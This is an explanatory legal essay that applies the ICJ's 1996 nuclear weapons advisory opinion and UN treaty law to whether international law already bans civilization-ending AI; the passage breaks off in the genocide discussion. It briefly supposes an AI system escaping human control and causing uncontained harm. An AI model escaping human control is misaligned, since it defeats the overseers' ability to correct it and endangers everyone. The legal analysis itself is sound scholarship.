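# The 1996 nuclear weapons advisory opinion and the legality of AI that could end humanity

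## What the World Court and the Human Rights Committee can decide

The International Court of Justice, or World Court, is the main judicial body of the United Nations. Its fifteen judges decide disputes between states and give legal advice to UN bodies. In 1996 the Court advised the UN General Assembly on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the judges split seven to seven on the central part of the answer. The Human Rights Committee is a group of 18 independent experts who monitor compliance with the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2018 the Committee declared the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction incompatible with respect for the right to life.

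Both texts bear on the newer question of whether existing international law already forbids an artificial intelligence capability that could end the human species, or whether states would have to make a new rule. The answer depends partly on what the Court and the Committee have the power to decide, because neither can make law for states as a parliament does for its citizens.

Civilization-ending AI is an AI system whose use, or escape from human control, could destroy civilization or the human species. Experts disagree about whether and when anyone could build one. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice singled out the weapons' destructive capacity, the untold suffering they can cause, and the damage they can do to generations to come. An AI able to end civilization would have the same features, which is why the two invite comparison.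 The comparison is weaker in other respects. A warhead does nothing until someone launches it, whereas an AI system might do the damage without an order from anyone. Governments control warheads, while private companies build much of the most advanced AI and sell it for ordinary work. The line between civilian and military AI is also blurred. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the same models and chips have moved into the battlefield", as Donmez (2026) reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*.

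### Advisory opinions and judgments

An advisory opinion is the Court's answer to a legal question from a UN body. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask about any legal question. Other UN bodies and specialised agencies may ask only if authorised, and only about issues within the scope of their activities, while states and individuals may not ask at all, as a Swiss government explainer sets out. When the World Health Organization also asked about nuclear weapons, the Court applied this limit on agencies and turned the request away for lack of jurisdiction. According to *Lawmaking Through Advisory Opinions*, an article in the *German Law Journal*, the power to ask is given to bodies that cannot be parties to a case, so that requesting an opinion does not become a substitute for suing.

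Owada (2011), in *Speech by H.E. Judge Hisashi Owada*, counted 21 bodies that could request advisory opinions from the Court and 26 opinions since 1948. The General Assembly had requested 16 of them and the Security Council only one. Owada was the Court's president at the time but spoke in a personal capacity.

Under its Statute, the treaty that sets out its powers, the Court "may" give an opinion, and the judges read that word as allowing them to refuse. By 1996 the present Court had never used this discretion to refuse a request. Some states urged it to do so over nuclear weapons, arguing that the question was vague and abstract, that an answer might harm disarmament talks, and that the judges would end up making law. The Court found no "compelling reasons" to refuse. It held that political aspects and motives do not stop a question from being a legal one. A request about AI would probably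 meet the same objections, and on this reasoning they would probably fail.

An advisory opinion binds no one, not even the body that asked for it, Owada explained, although states can agree beforehand to accept one as decisive, as they did for disputes between the United Nations and its members over the organisation's privileges and immunities. John Bassett Moore, a judge on the Court's predecessor between the world wars, wrote that a court would rank below a tribunal of conciliation if those requesting its advice were "wholly at liberty to reject" it. Owada expressed the more common view that an opinion has great persuasive force as an authoritative statement of the law.

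That view rests on a distinction between the opinion and the rules it describes. If the Court advises that a customary rule forbids some conduct, states must follow the rule because it is custom, and the opinion is strong evidence that the rule exists. A government that disagrees can answer that the judges misread the law, and the opinion alone gives nobody a way to force that government to comply.

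The effect of an advisory opinion then depends largely on how states receive it. Ninety-one states and entities filed statements before the Court gave its climate opinion of July 2025, the most in any advisory proceeding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*. In May 2026 the General Assembly backed that opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions (allAfrica, 2026). The United States and Russia, which hold the largest nuclear arsenals, both voted against. An opinion can therefore have the support of most states without persuading the governments whose conduct matters most.

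When the International Court of Justice decides a case between states, its judgment binds the parties, but only for that case, and nobody can appeal. Under the Court's Statute, only states can be parties, and the Court needs their consent. They can consent by referring a dispute together, by each making a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction, or by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the Court. When Nicaragua sued Germany, it relied on both states' standing declarations and on such a clause in the Genocide Convention. On 19 November 2026, in a case between The Gambia and Myanmar, the Court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. This was the first time it had found a state responsible for committing genocide. Anews' *UN defends International Criminal Court as ‘crucial’ for international justice* (2026) quotes a UN spokesperson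 describing the ruling as "binding, final, and without appeal".

The need for consent strongly protects a nuclear power, or a state with leading AI companies, from judgments but not from advisory opinions. Such a state can refuse to let anyone sue it over its arsenal, but it has no veto in the General Assembly, where a majority can ask the Court what the law on such arsenals is. The drawback is that the Court answers in the abstract. The judges in 1996 had no particular strike or target to consider, and Owada called it a matter of speculation whether the Court could have made all the same points in a concrete dispute.

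### General comments

The Committee's work is narrower because it concerns a single treaty. According to UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, every state that joins the Covenant must report on how it is carrying out the rights, first after one year and then usually every four years, and the Committee responds with concerns and recommendations. The Committee also considers individuals' complaints against particular states, and keeps each complaint confidential until it reaches a decision.

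A general comment is the Committee's published interpretation of the Covenant on a recurring legal issue. The Committee addresses it to all the member states at once, without accusing any of them. Committees of this kind consult, draft and then adopt general comments, according to *General comments*, a guide from the International Service for Human Rights. *Giving Meaning and Effect to Human Rights*, a paper on the work of the Committee's members, reports that the Human Rights Committee now takes several rounds of public input and debates the text in open session.

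States can dispute a general comment because nothing in the Covenant obliges them to accept the Committee's reading. Article 40 lets the Committee send comments to the member states and lets the states reply with observations. Governments negotiated and ratified the Covenant, but the comments come from experts who do not represent their governments. A government that dislikes a comment can therefore argue that the experts have gone beyond the treaty, as some did over General Comment 36, the 2018 text on the right to life.

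The main argument for deferring to the Committee is that it has spent decades reading reports and complaints under this one treaty. The Court accepted a version of this argument in a 2010 judgment between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, saying that it had no duty to follow the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant but should give it great weight. A state that rejects a general comment can still win the argument before the Court, but it starts at a disadvantage.

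### How a rule comes to bind states

Advisory opinions and general comments are not sources of law. Under Article 38 of its Statute, the International Court of Justice applies treaties, international custom and the general principles of law, and it uses judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars only as "subsidiary means" for determining the rules. A claim that international law forbids civilization-ending AI must therefore rest on a treaty, custom or a general principle.

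Treaties are the simplest source of law because they bind the states that join them, but no treaty among all states governs AI. Donmez reported that at the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, urged governments to act without waiting for a structure that all 193 UN members accept.

Customary international law binds even states that have signed no treaty on the subject. The Court's Statute describes it as "a general practice accepted as law". States must generally behave in a certain way, and they must do so in the belief that the law requires it, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Without that belief, a practice is only a habit, or a policy that a government can drop.

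When the International Court of Justice gave its opinion, no state had used a nuclear weapon in war for fifty years. Some governments took this as proof of a legal duty, while others attributed it to deterrence and reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence. With states so divided, the Court could not find that the second requirement, *opinio juris*, was met. Large majorities in the General Assembly had voted year after year for resolutions calling for a convention against any use, but the Court read these as showing a desire for a ban rather than a belief that one was already in force. In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews reported. That is a strong statement of policy, but a lawyer would still struggle to show from it that the three governments think the law forbids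 them to use the weapons.

A customary rule specific to civilization-ending AI seems even further off. No state is known to have had such a system and refrained from using it, so there is hardly any practice that states could regard as legally required. But older customary rules, such as those on self-defence and the protection of civilians, apply to whatever means a state chooses, including new technologies.

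General principles of law cover some questions that treaties and custom leave open. The International Law Commission, which the General Assembly established in 1947 to help develop and codify international law, recognises two kinds. The first kind comes from national legal systems, and a lawyer relying on such a principle must show that it is common to the world's various legal systems and suits relations between states. The second kind formed within the international legal system. The commission adopted its conclusions on these principles on second reading in April 2026, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026).

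The absence of a legal rule does not amount to a ban. In 1996 the Court observed that states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them, and that a weapon needs no prior authorisation to be lawful. By the same reasoning, anyone who says the law already rules out a dangerous AI would have to show that it does.

### The two bodies of law on force

The legality of any use of force under international law depends on two separate questions. The first is whether the state may resort to force at all, which the UN Charter governs. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack, and the Security Council can also authorise military action. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate to the attack. These rules apply to every weapon. If using force in a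 given case would be unlawful, threatening to use it is also unlawful.

The other question is how states may fight, which humanitarian law governs. States must never make civilians the object of attack, and so must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. They also must not cause combatants unnecessary suffering. These rules bind attacker and defender equally.

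A state has to satisfy both the UN Charter and humanitarian law. An invasion breaks the Charter even if the invader spares civilians, and a state defending itself against invasion still breaks humanitarian law if it flattens a city. The two bodies of law are hardest to reconcile when a state claims that only a weapon forbidden by humanitarian law can save it from destruction. The Court divided on this point in 1996.

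The law on the use of force applies when a state threatens or uses force, and the law of armed conflict applies when a state is fighting. If a company loses control of an AI system in peacetime, neither the company nor its government has done any of these things. Any existing rule against losing control in this way would have to come from elsewhere, such as human rights law or the duty to prevent harm to other states.

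### What "precedent" means in international law

International law has no system of precedent like the one that requires English and American courts to follow the earlier rulings of the courts above them. Under Article 59 of the Statute, a decision of the Court binds only the parties and only in that case. Under draft conclusion 6 of the International Law Commission's *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025), all international courts may follow earlier decisions on the same or similar issues, but those decisions "do not constitute legally binding precedent" unless a specific rule provides otherwise. The commission has adopted this text only on first reading, so it may still change.

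In practice, the Court regularly relies on its earlier judgments and opinions. When it explained in 1996 that self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, it quoted its 1986 judgment between Nicaragua and the United States. The Court's advice can also become treaty law. In 1951 it gave an advisory opinion on reservations to the Genocide Convention, which are statements by which a joining state excludes part of the treaty. It said that a reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The opinion was not binding, but states later wrote that test into the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and the Court developed it in a 2006 judgment between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, as Owada recounted. The Committee also works from its earlier texts and can rewrite them, as it did when General Comment 36 replaced two comments from the 1980s.

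Earlier statements are persuasive but not binding, so their weight varies. The International Law Commission's factors for assessing that weight include the quality of the reasoning, the level of agreement among those involved, the reception by states, and whether the reasoning still holds after later developments. By these measures, the unanimous parts of the 1996 opinion should carry more weight than the part on which the judges split evenly. The commission also accepts that the work of expert bodies may help to establish what a rule is. It does not name the Human Rights Committee, but the description fits. The Committee's expertise would add to the weight of General Comment 36, while objections from some governments would reduce it.

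Applying the nuclear texts to AI is an argument by analogy, and it holds only where the reasons behind the original ruling also apply to AI. The Court's concern for future generations applies easily to a system that could end the species. An opponent would reply that in 1996 the judges knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what nuclear weapons do, while the harm from civilization-ending AI is a forecast, and a court may want more than a forecast before it treats the two alike. Some of the nuclear material will not apply to AI at all. For example, several states have promised by treaty not to use nuclear weapons in Latin America or the South Pacific, and an analogy cannot extend those promises to AI.

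## How the Court answered the nuclear weapons question in 1996

On 15 December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the Court, in resolution 49/75 K, whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted under international law". The preamble recalled seven earlier resolutions in which the Assembly had declared the use of nuclear weapons a violation of the UN Charter and a crime against humanity, so the sponsors presumably hoped the judges would confirm a position the Assembly had held since 1961. According to *On the Legality of Nuclear Deterrence* (Highsmith, 2019), 78 states voted for the request, 43 voted against, 38 abstained and 26 did not vote. Highsmith, who spent thirty years as a lawyer at the US State Department, adds that the nuclear-weapon states and most of their allies did not want the Court to take up the issue.

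Twenty-eight states filed written statements with the International Court of Justice, and twenty-two spoke at hearings in October and November 1995, which also covered the World Health Organization's separate request. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke as part of Japan's delegation. The United States, Russia, Britain and France took part, but China, the fifth state that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as a nuclear power, did not. Fourteen judges delivered an opinion of 105 paragraphs on 8 July 1996.

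### The quarrel over "permitted"

The English and French versions of the question did not quite match. The French text asked about recourse to nuclear weapons "en toute circonstance", which can mean "in every circumstance", and it is easy to answer no to that question. In paragraph 20 the Court declined to address the difference, because the Assembly plainly wanted to know whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was legal.

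Several states objected to the word "permitted" because it implied that they needed permission, when in their view a sovereign state may do anything that no treaty or customary rule forbids. They relied on the *Lotus* case, a 1927 dispute between France and Turkey, in which the Court's predecessor said that restrictions on the independence of states could not be presumed. Lawyers call this the *Lotus* presumption. The same states also cited the Court's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, which said that no rule limits a sovereign state's level of armaments unless that state has accepted the rule. Other states doubted whether *Lotus* still had that authority or fitted this case, and pointed out that the 1986 remark was about having weapons, not using them (paragraph 21).

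The presumption matters most when the law is unclear. If states are free to do whatever no rule forbids, unclear law favours the state with the weapon, but if they need permission, it favours everyone else. In paragraph 22 the Court found that it did not have to choose between these presumptions, because the nuclear powers in the proceedings either accepted or did not dispute that international law, particularly humanitarian law, limited what they could do. The burden of proof therefore had no particular significance.

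The Court did not avoid the *Lotus* question for long. In paragraph 52 it said that a weapon needs no prior authorisation to be lawful, which in practice was close to the *Lotus* side of the argument, since the judges then looked for a ban rather than a permit. When they later found part of the law unclear, they had no agreed rule for what follows from that, and lawyers still argue about it. *The Advisory Opinion on nuclear weapons*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, puts much of the blame on the General Assembly for framing the question badly and in the abstract.

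### Choosing the applicable law

Opponents of nuclear weapons invoked several bodies of law besides the law of armed conflict, but the Court gave each a limited role. On the right to life, it said that whether a killing in war is arbitrary depends on the law of armed conflict. On genocide, it said that the prohibition would be relevant only if the user intended to destroy a protected group, which would depend on the facts of each case.

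The Court answered the environmental argument at greater length, in paragraphs 27 to 33. Some states cited treaties from 1977 that prohibit certain kinds of widespread and lasting environmental damage in war, along with the Stockholm and Rio declarations on damage to other states' environments. Others replied that these treaties were not about nuclear weapons, or that they had not accepted the relevant parts. The Court agreed that states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. It described the environment as the living space and health of human beings, "including generations unborn". But it did not believe that states had meant the treaties to take away their right of self-defence. A state must consider environmental damage when it judges whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, but the damage does not by itself rule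 out the attack. The Court added that the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places "powerful constraints" on the states that have accepted its environmental rules.

In paragraph 34, the Court concluded that the most directly relevant law was the UN Charter's rules on the use of force, the law of armed conflict, and any treaties specifically on nuclear weapons.

### Weapons that could "destroy all civilization"

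Before applying that law, the Court described the effects of nuclear weapons in paragraph 35. It said that they release immense heat and energy, far more than other weapons do, along with powerful and prolonged radiation, which was said to be peculiar to nuclear weapons. The Court concluded that nobody could contain their destructive power in space or time, and that they could "destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". Radiation could also damage food supplies and cause genetic defects in future generations.

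In paragraph 36, the Court said it was "imperative" to take account of the characteristics it had described in order to apply the Charter and humanitarian law correctly. It treated the weapons' destructive potential as a fact to consider under existing rules. That potential could make the rules much harder to satisfy, but the Court did not say that a weapon is unlawful simply because it could destroy civilization.

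Advocates of AI restrictions would want to borrow this passage more than any other, but it helps their case less than it first seems to. Although AI has no counterpart to radiation, the point about containment still applies, because a system that had escaped human control might also do harm without limits in space or time. A court that followed paragraph 36 would weigh that danger when applying any rules that already covered the conduct, but it would still need such a rule to call the conduct unlawful.

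### Force, threats and possession

In paragraphs 37 to 50 the Court considered the UN Charter, which does not mention any particular weapon. A weapon that is already illegal in itself does not become legal because a state uses it in self-defence. According to paragraph 42, the requirement that self-defence be proportionate might not rule out nuclear weapons in every case, but any use would also have to comply with humanitarian law.

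Some states argued that using nuclear weapons could never be proportionate, because a first strike would probably lead to more and so to devastation out of all proportion to the original attack. The Court did not try to quantify this risk or ask whether tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, could be precise enough to reduce it. It said only that states should bear the "profound risks" in mind if they believed they could respond with nuclear weapons proportionately (paragraph 43). This left the first assessment of a possibly civilization-ending risk to the government proposing to take it. The passage gives relatively weak support to the view that a high enough risk of catastrophe makes conduct illegal.

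The Court treated threats more strictly. States often announce that they will use certain weapons if someone attacks them. Under paragraph 47, such an announcement is an unlawful threat if the force itself would be unlawful "for whatever reason". A state may not, for example, threaten force to take territory or to make another state follow a particular economic policy. No government, including those that defended deterrence, told the Court that it could lawfully threaten force it could not lawfully use.

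Deterrence is the policy of discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would gain nothing. In paragraph 48, the Court accepted that deterrence works only if the intention to use the weapons is credible, and that having nuclear weapons may suggest a readiness to use them. Some states argued that possession is itself a threat, but the Court said that whether it amounts to an unlawful threat depends on whether the planned use would be aggressive or, if defensive, would inevitably be unnecessary or disproportionate. Possession alone therefore does not breach the Charter. A government that owned a dangerous AI system could make the same argument, but the argument would fail if the government announced that it would release the system against a rival in circumstances where doing so would be illegal.

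The judges did not rule on belligerent reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state commits in war to make its enemy obey the law, except to say that any right to them would also be subject to proportionality. Nor did they consider a state using a nuclear weapon inside its own borders, because no government had raised it (paragraph 50). A state is unlikely to do that, but the domestic case matters more for AI, because an accident could start in the developer's own country.

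### Why the Court found no specific ban

The Court first looked for a ban in treaties. Opponents of nuclear weapons argued that old prohibitions on poison covered these weapons: an 1899 declaration on asphyxiating gases, the 1907 Hague Regulations, and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which also mentions "analogous" materials and devices. The Court replied in paragraphs 55 and 56 that states had always understood these texts to mean weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate, and that the parties had never treated them as covering nuclear weapons. The poisonous effect of radiation was therefore not enough to bring nuclear weapons under these treaties.

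The Court gives its more general reason in paragraphs 57 and 58. States had outlawed other weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Two decades of talks on nuclear weapons had produced treaties limiting who may acquire them and where states may deploy and test them, but no general prohibition on their use.

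Opponents said that so many partial treaties showed a complete prohibition was emerging. Defenders said that to accept five states' possession of nuclear weapons, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, is to accept that those states might use them. They also said the nuclear powers' promises not to use nuclear weapons against certain countries would make little sense if every nuclear attack were already illegal. Highsmith considers this argument decisive. The Court noted that the nuclear powers had attached conditions to their promises. France, for instance, kept its full right of self-defence when it signed the protocols on Latin America and the South Pacific, and the other parties to those treaties did not object. In paragraphs 62 and 63 the Court concluded that the treaties foreshadowed a prohibition but did not amount to one.

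Arguing that treaties already ban civilization-ending AI would be even harder than arguing that they banned nuclear weapons. The judges declined to read the word "poison" as covering radiation, and they gave weight to the absence of a dedicated treaty even though states had been negotiating over nuclear weapons for decades. AI is covered by far fewer partial treaties that could support an argument that a ban is coming.

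The Court then turned to customary law, in paragraphs 64 to 73. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but states disagreed about why, so the judges could not find *opinio juris*. The nuclear powers said that the circumstances justifying use had fortunately not arisen.

The Court found that the General Assembly's resolutions did not establish a rule specifically against nuclear weapons. In paragraph 70 it accepted that resolutions can help to show what states believe the law to be, and that a series of them can show a belief developing. But many states had voted against these resolutions or abstained. The Court also inferred from the first of them, resolution 1653 of 1961, that no specific rule existed at the time, because the Assembly would not have needed to reach its conclusion by applying general rules of war if one had (paragraph 72). Some states argued that the resolutions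 did not claim to create a rule, and only applied old customary rules that a few negative votes could not undo. The Court considered those old rules separately, under humanitarian law.

In paragraph 73, the Court described a tension in customary law between a "nascent" *opinio juris* against nuclear weapons and a "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence". In *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, Ticehurst (1997) recounts that the United States had argued that custom could not form over the objection of the nuclear states, whose interests it would affect most. Highsmith similarly cites an earlier judgment in which the Court looked for uniform practice that included the states "specially affected" by a rule. Ticehurst is troubled that this reasoning lets the states that own a weapon block a customary ban that most others may want. If lawyers applied the same reasoning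 to AI, the few governments with leading developers would have the strongest say over any new customary rule against it.

### Humanitarian law and weapons of the future

The Court found no specific ban on nuclear weapons, so it asked whether the general rules of humanitarian law prohibited them. It identified two "cardinal" principles, the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants and the ban on causing combatants unnecessary suffering, which means harm greater than a legitimate military objective makes unavoidable (paragraph 78). Because these rules are so basic to respect for human beings, the Court called them "intransgressible" principles of customary law, which bind every state whether or not it has ratified the treaties containing them (paragraph 79). It did not decide whether they also belong to *jus cogens*, the small set of rules from which no treaty can release a state.

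In paragraph 86 the Court held that humanitarian law governs nuclear weapons, as it does every form of warfare and every other weapon, past or present, and "those of the future". A few writers had doubted that it covered nuclear weapons, because most of its rules were older than the bomb and the diplomats who drafted the Geneva Conventions in 1949 and their protocols in 1977 had left nuclear weapons aside. No government had argued that it did not, and the judges quoted Russia, Britain and the United States accepting that the law of war governs nuclear weapons.

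This is probably the opinion's most useful holding for AI. A state that used an AI system as a weapon could not claim that the technology was too new for the law of war to apply. Greenwood, in *The law of weaponry*, found the Court's treatment of nuclear weapons inconclusive and in several respects unsatisfactory, but thought it had shown that principles from the nineteenth century could work well into the twenty-first. However, the holding covers only weapons and warfare, so it would not apply to an AI system that a company sells for office work unless someone used it in an attack.

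The Court also relied on the Martens Clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Martens proposed it to break a deadlock over how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The large powers wanted to be free to execute them, and the smaller ones wanted them treated as lawful combatants. In its modern version, the clause provides that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles that come from custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". The Court said the clause had proved an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology (paragraph 78) and that its continuing force was beyond doubt (paragraph 87).

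The Court did not say what the Martens Clause requires. Ticehurst distinguishes three readings. On the narrowest, the clause is only a reminder that custom still applies after states sign a treaty. On a wider reading, conduct is not lawful merely because no treaty prohibits it. On the widest, humanity and public conscience are legal standards in their own right, so a weapon could be unlawful because it offends them. Russia told the Court that the clause was redundant now that states had completed a code of the laws of war. Britain took a narrow view and said that opponents of nuclear weapons still had to find a customary prohibition. Australia went furthest the other way, arguing that weapons with such disastrous effects were no longer compatible with public conscience.

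The 1996 opinion gives little support to the widest reading, though that reading is attractive to anyone worried about a technology that no treaty covers. If the judges had accepted it, they could have asked directly whether nuclear weapons offend public conscience, and they did not. Ticehurst quotes Greenwood's objection that public conscience is too vague to be the basis of a separate rule of law, but prefers a broad reading himself because powerful states could otherwise control the law by refusing to sign treaties. The choice of evidence for public conscience would also matter. Nauru wanted the Court to consider declarations by lawyers and private organisations, whereas Judge Shahabuddeen would have considered only authoritative sources, such as General Assembly resolutions.

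The Court also considered neutrality, the law protecting states that stay out of a war. Some states argued that fallout would cross into neutral territory, so even an attack confined to the enemy's land could violate a neutral state's rights. In paragraph 89 the Court held that neutrality applies in all international armed conflicts, whatever the weapon. It did not define what neutrality requires, which left open whether harm that spreads by accident violates it.

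### "Scarcely reconcilable", but not always unlawful

Everyone now agreed that humanitarian law applied to nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about whether it prohibited every use. Britain argued that the effects would vary greatly, and that a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians (paragraph 91). Other states answered that blast, heat and radiation are by nature uncontrollable, so nuclear weapons can never be used in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians and are unlawful in every circumstance (paragraph 92).

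The Court accepted neither position. It noted that the states defending limited use had not described the precise circumstances that would justify it or shown that it would stay limited (paragraph 94). It said that using nuclear weapons, given their characteristics, "seems scarcely reconcilable" with the rules on distinction and unnecessary suffering, but that it did not have enough to conclude "with certainty" that every use would break those rules (paragraph 95).

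Because the Assembly's question included the phrase "in any circumstance", one plausible exception was enough to defeat a total ban. An attack on a warship at sea was such an exception, and the Court had seen no proof that it would be either lawful or unlawful. Lawyers for a government with a powerful AI system could follow Britain's approach and describe a narrow military use with few civilian victims, and a court might hesitate to rule it out in advance. This argument would be weaker if the danger came from losing control of the system, because the government would then have to show that the use could stay narrow.

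In paragraph 96, the Court added that it could not lose sight of every state's right to survival, or ignore the policy of deterrence that a considerable part of the international community had followed for years. It concluded in paragraph 97 that it could not say definitively whether a state may lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when its survival is at stake.

Paragraph 105 contains the formal answer, on which the judges voted part by part.

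| Part of paragraph 105 | What the judges voted on | Votes | Judges against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreeing to give the opinion | 13–1 | Oda |
| 2A | No custom or treaty specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | 14–0 | None |
| 2B | No custom or treaty contains a comprehensive and universal ban on nuclear weapons as such | 11–3 | Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry, Koroma |
| 2C | Nuclear threats or force that breach Article 2(4) of the Charter and fail the conditions of Article 51 are unlawful | 14–0 | None |
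| 2D | Any threat or use should also comply with the law of armed conflict and with treaties and undertakings on nuclear weapons | 14–0 | None |
| 2E | Threat or use would generally break the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot say whether this holds in extreme self-defence when a state's survival is at stake | 7–7, carried by President Bedjaoui's casting vote | Schwebel, Oda, Guillaume, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry, Koroma, Higgins |
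| 2F | States must pursue and conclude negotiations leading to complete nuclear disarmament | 14–0 | None |

Ten of the fourteen judges appear to have thought that nuclear weapons are at least generally unlawful, even though the vote on part 2E was tied seven to seven. Part 2E joined a general rule to an uncertain exception, and a judge could vote against it because of either half. Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma voted against 2E, but they had also voted against the statement in 2B that no universal ban exists, so they can be counted with the seven who voted for 2E.

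The unanimous parts are less informative than they appear. Under 2C and 2D, a nuclear attack is illegal if it breaks the rules on force or on armed conflict, which was already true of an attack with any other weapon. Part 2F adds a new point about disarmament, although no state had asked about it.

### How lawyers have read the answer since

Those who see a near-total prohibition start from the word "generally" in part 2E. They read illegality as the rule, with doubt only about a state close to destruction. They can add that nobody gave the Court a convincing example of lawful use, and that the judges said in paragraph 104 that all the grounds in the opinion should be read together, including those missing from the final vote. In *Nuclear Weapons and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, Moxley, Burroughs and Granoff (2011) extended the legal criticism to policy, setting out how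 a posture that complied with international law and aimed at abolition might differ from the one the Obama administration adopted in 2010.

The most confident statement of the opposite reading is Ford (2021), *Law and Its Limits Left of Launch*, an article in a US Army legal journal. Ford argues that states may do whatever international law does not clearly prohibit, so if the Court could not conclude that nuclear use was unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, such use is lawful, and so is threatening it. He also argues that a first strike can be legal, since a state may defend itself against an imminent attack, even a non-nuclear one. In his view the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons changes nothing, because no state that has nuclear weapons, or relies on an ally's, had joined it.

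Ford's conclusion depends on the *Lotus* presumption, which the Court declined to apply or reject in paragraph 22. President Bedjaoui, who cast the deciding vote, wrote separately that the *Lotus* judges in 1927 had given a green light, whereas his Court "does not feel able to give a signal either way" (quoted in Reinicke 2025, *The Nuclear Question*). The wording of part 2E supports Bedjaoui, since it leaves open whether such use is lawful or unlawful. Ford would answer that a state cannot break a rule that nobody can show to exist. That may be right as legal theory, but it is hard to call it the Court's holding.

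Ford's evidence from state policy also doesn't match the opinion. He writes that US policy closely tracks the opinion because it reserves nuclear use for "extreme circumstances". But the policy he describes protects the "vital interests" of the United States and its allies. A state's vital interests may be at risk when its survival is not, and the Court was uncertain only about cases where a state's survival was at stake.

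Highsmith takes the same side more cautiously. He agrees with the Court that humanitarian law requires case-by-case judgment, and he concedes that most realistic nuclear attacks might well fail the tests of proportionality and distinction. But he defends deterrence, at least against nuclear attack, because he thinks a general policy of deterrence covers too many possible responses to too many possible attacks to be analysed as a specific threat. This is a better argument than Ford's about what the opinion leaves open, because paragraph 48 makes the legality of a threat depend on the particular use envisaged. Its drawback is that the vaguer a government keeps its plans, the harder it becomes to apply the law to them.

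Other commentators think the Court did not really answer the question. *A non liquet on nuclear weapons* takes its title from the legal term for a finding that the law is not clear enough to decide a question, and calls the opinion "somewhat disappointing if not entirely unexpected". Reinicke explains the result as a compromise, arguing that a complete ban would have handicapped nuclear states that obey international law against rivals that do not, and that the nuclear powers would have ignored it anyway, somewhat damaging the Court's standing. The judges referred to deterrence and to the limits of their role but did not give these as their reasons, so Reinicke's account of their motives is a plausible guess.

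The disagreement over the *Lotus* presumption is the one most likely to carry over to AI. If Ford is right, a government developing a system that might end civilization could treat any doubt about the law as permission. If Bedjaoui is right, doubt means only that the judges have not decided, and a government that went ahead would risk breaking the law.

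## The argument that using nuclear weapons is genocide

Opponents of nuclear weapons had a particular reason to argue before the Court that using them is genocide. States agreed in the 1948 Genocide Convention that genocide is a crime in peace and in war, and no government claims a right to commit it in self-defence. If every use of a nuclear weapon were genocide, the judges could hardly have left open whether a state fighting for its survival may use one, as they did in their divided answer. They dealt with the argument in two sentences of paragraph 26.

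The Convention defines genocide in Article II, which the Court quoted in full. The definition begins with the perpetrator's state of mind, which must be an intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". It then lists five acts that count as genocide when someone commits them with that intent:

- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
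- deliberately imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, in whole or in part
- imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group
- forcibly transferring the group's children to another group

Lawyers call this state of mind specific intent, or *dolus specialis*, because it goes beyond the intent to kill. A militia that kills a hundred villagers to seize their land intends to kill them, but it commits genocide only if it also aims to destroy the group they belong to. It does not have to succeed in this aim. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, points out that the legal definition does not require killing on the scale of the Holocaust or, in principle, any killing at all.

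### The argument as the Court reported it

The International Court of Justice summarised the argument in a single sentence and attributed it only to "some States". Set out step by step, it runs as follows:

1. The use of nuclear weapons would cause an enormous number of deaths.
2. In certain cases, the victims could include members of a particular national, ethnic, racial or religious group.
3. The effects of nuclear weapons are well known, and whoever used them would have failed to take those effects into account.
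4. From that failure, one can infer that the user intended to destroy the group.

The Court did not identify the states that made this argument or record any reply from other governments, although it did record replies to the arguments about the right to life and the environment. The United States (1995) made a broader point in its written statement that would also serve as a reply. It said that the answer would depend on things that "can only be guessed at", including the weapon, the target and the risk to civilians, and that judges should not speculate about them.

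Almost nobody would dispute that a nuclear attack could kill an enormous number of people, many of them members of a protected group. Most wars also kill members of a protected group, because every country's population includes at least one national group. A nuclear attack on a city would also plainly involve two of the listed acts, killing and serious bodily harm. The argument therefore depends on the inference about intent.

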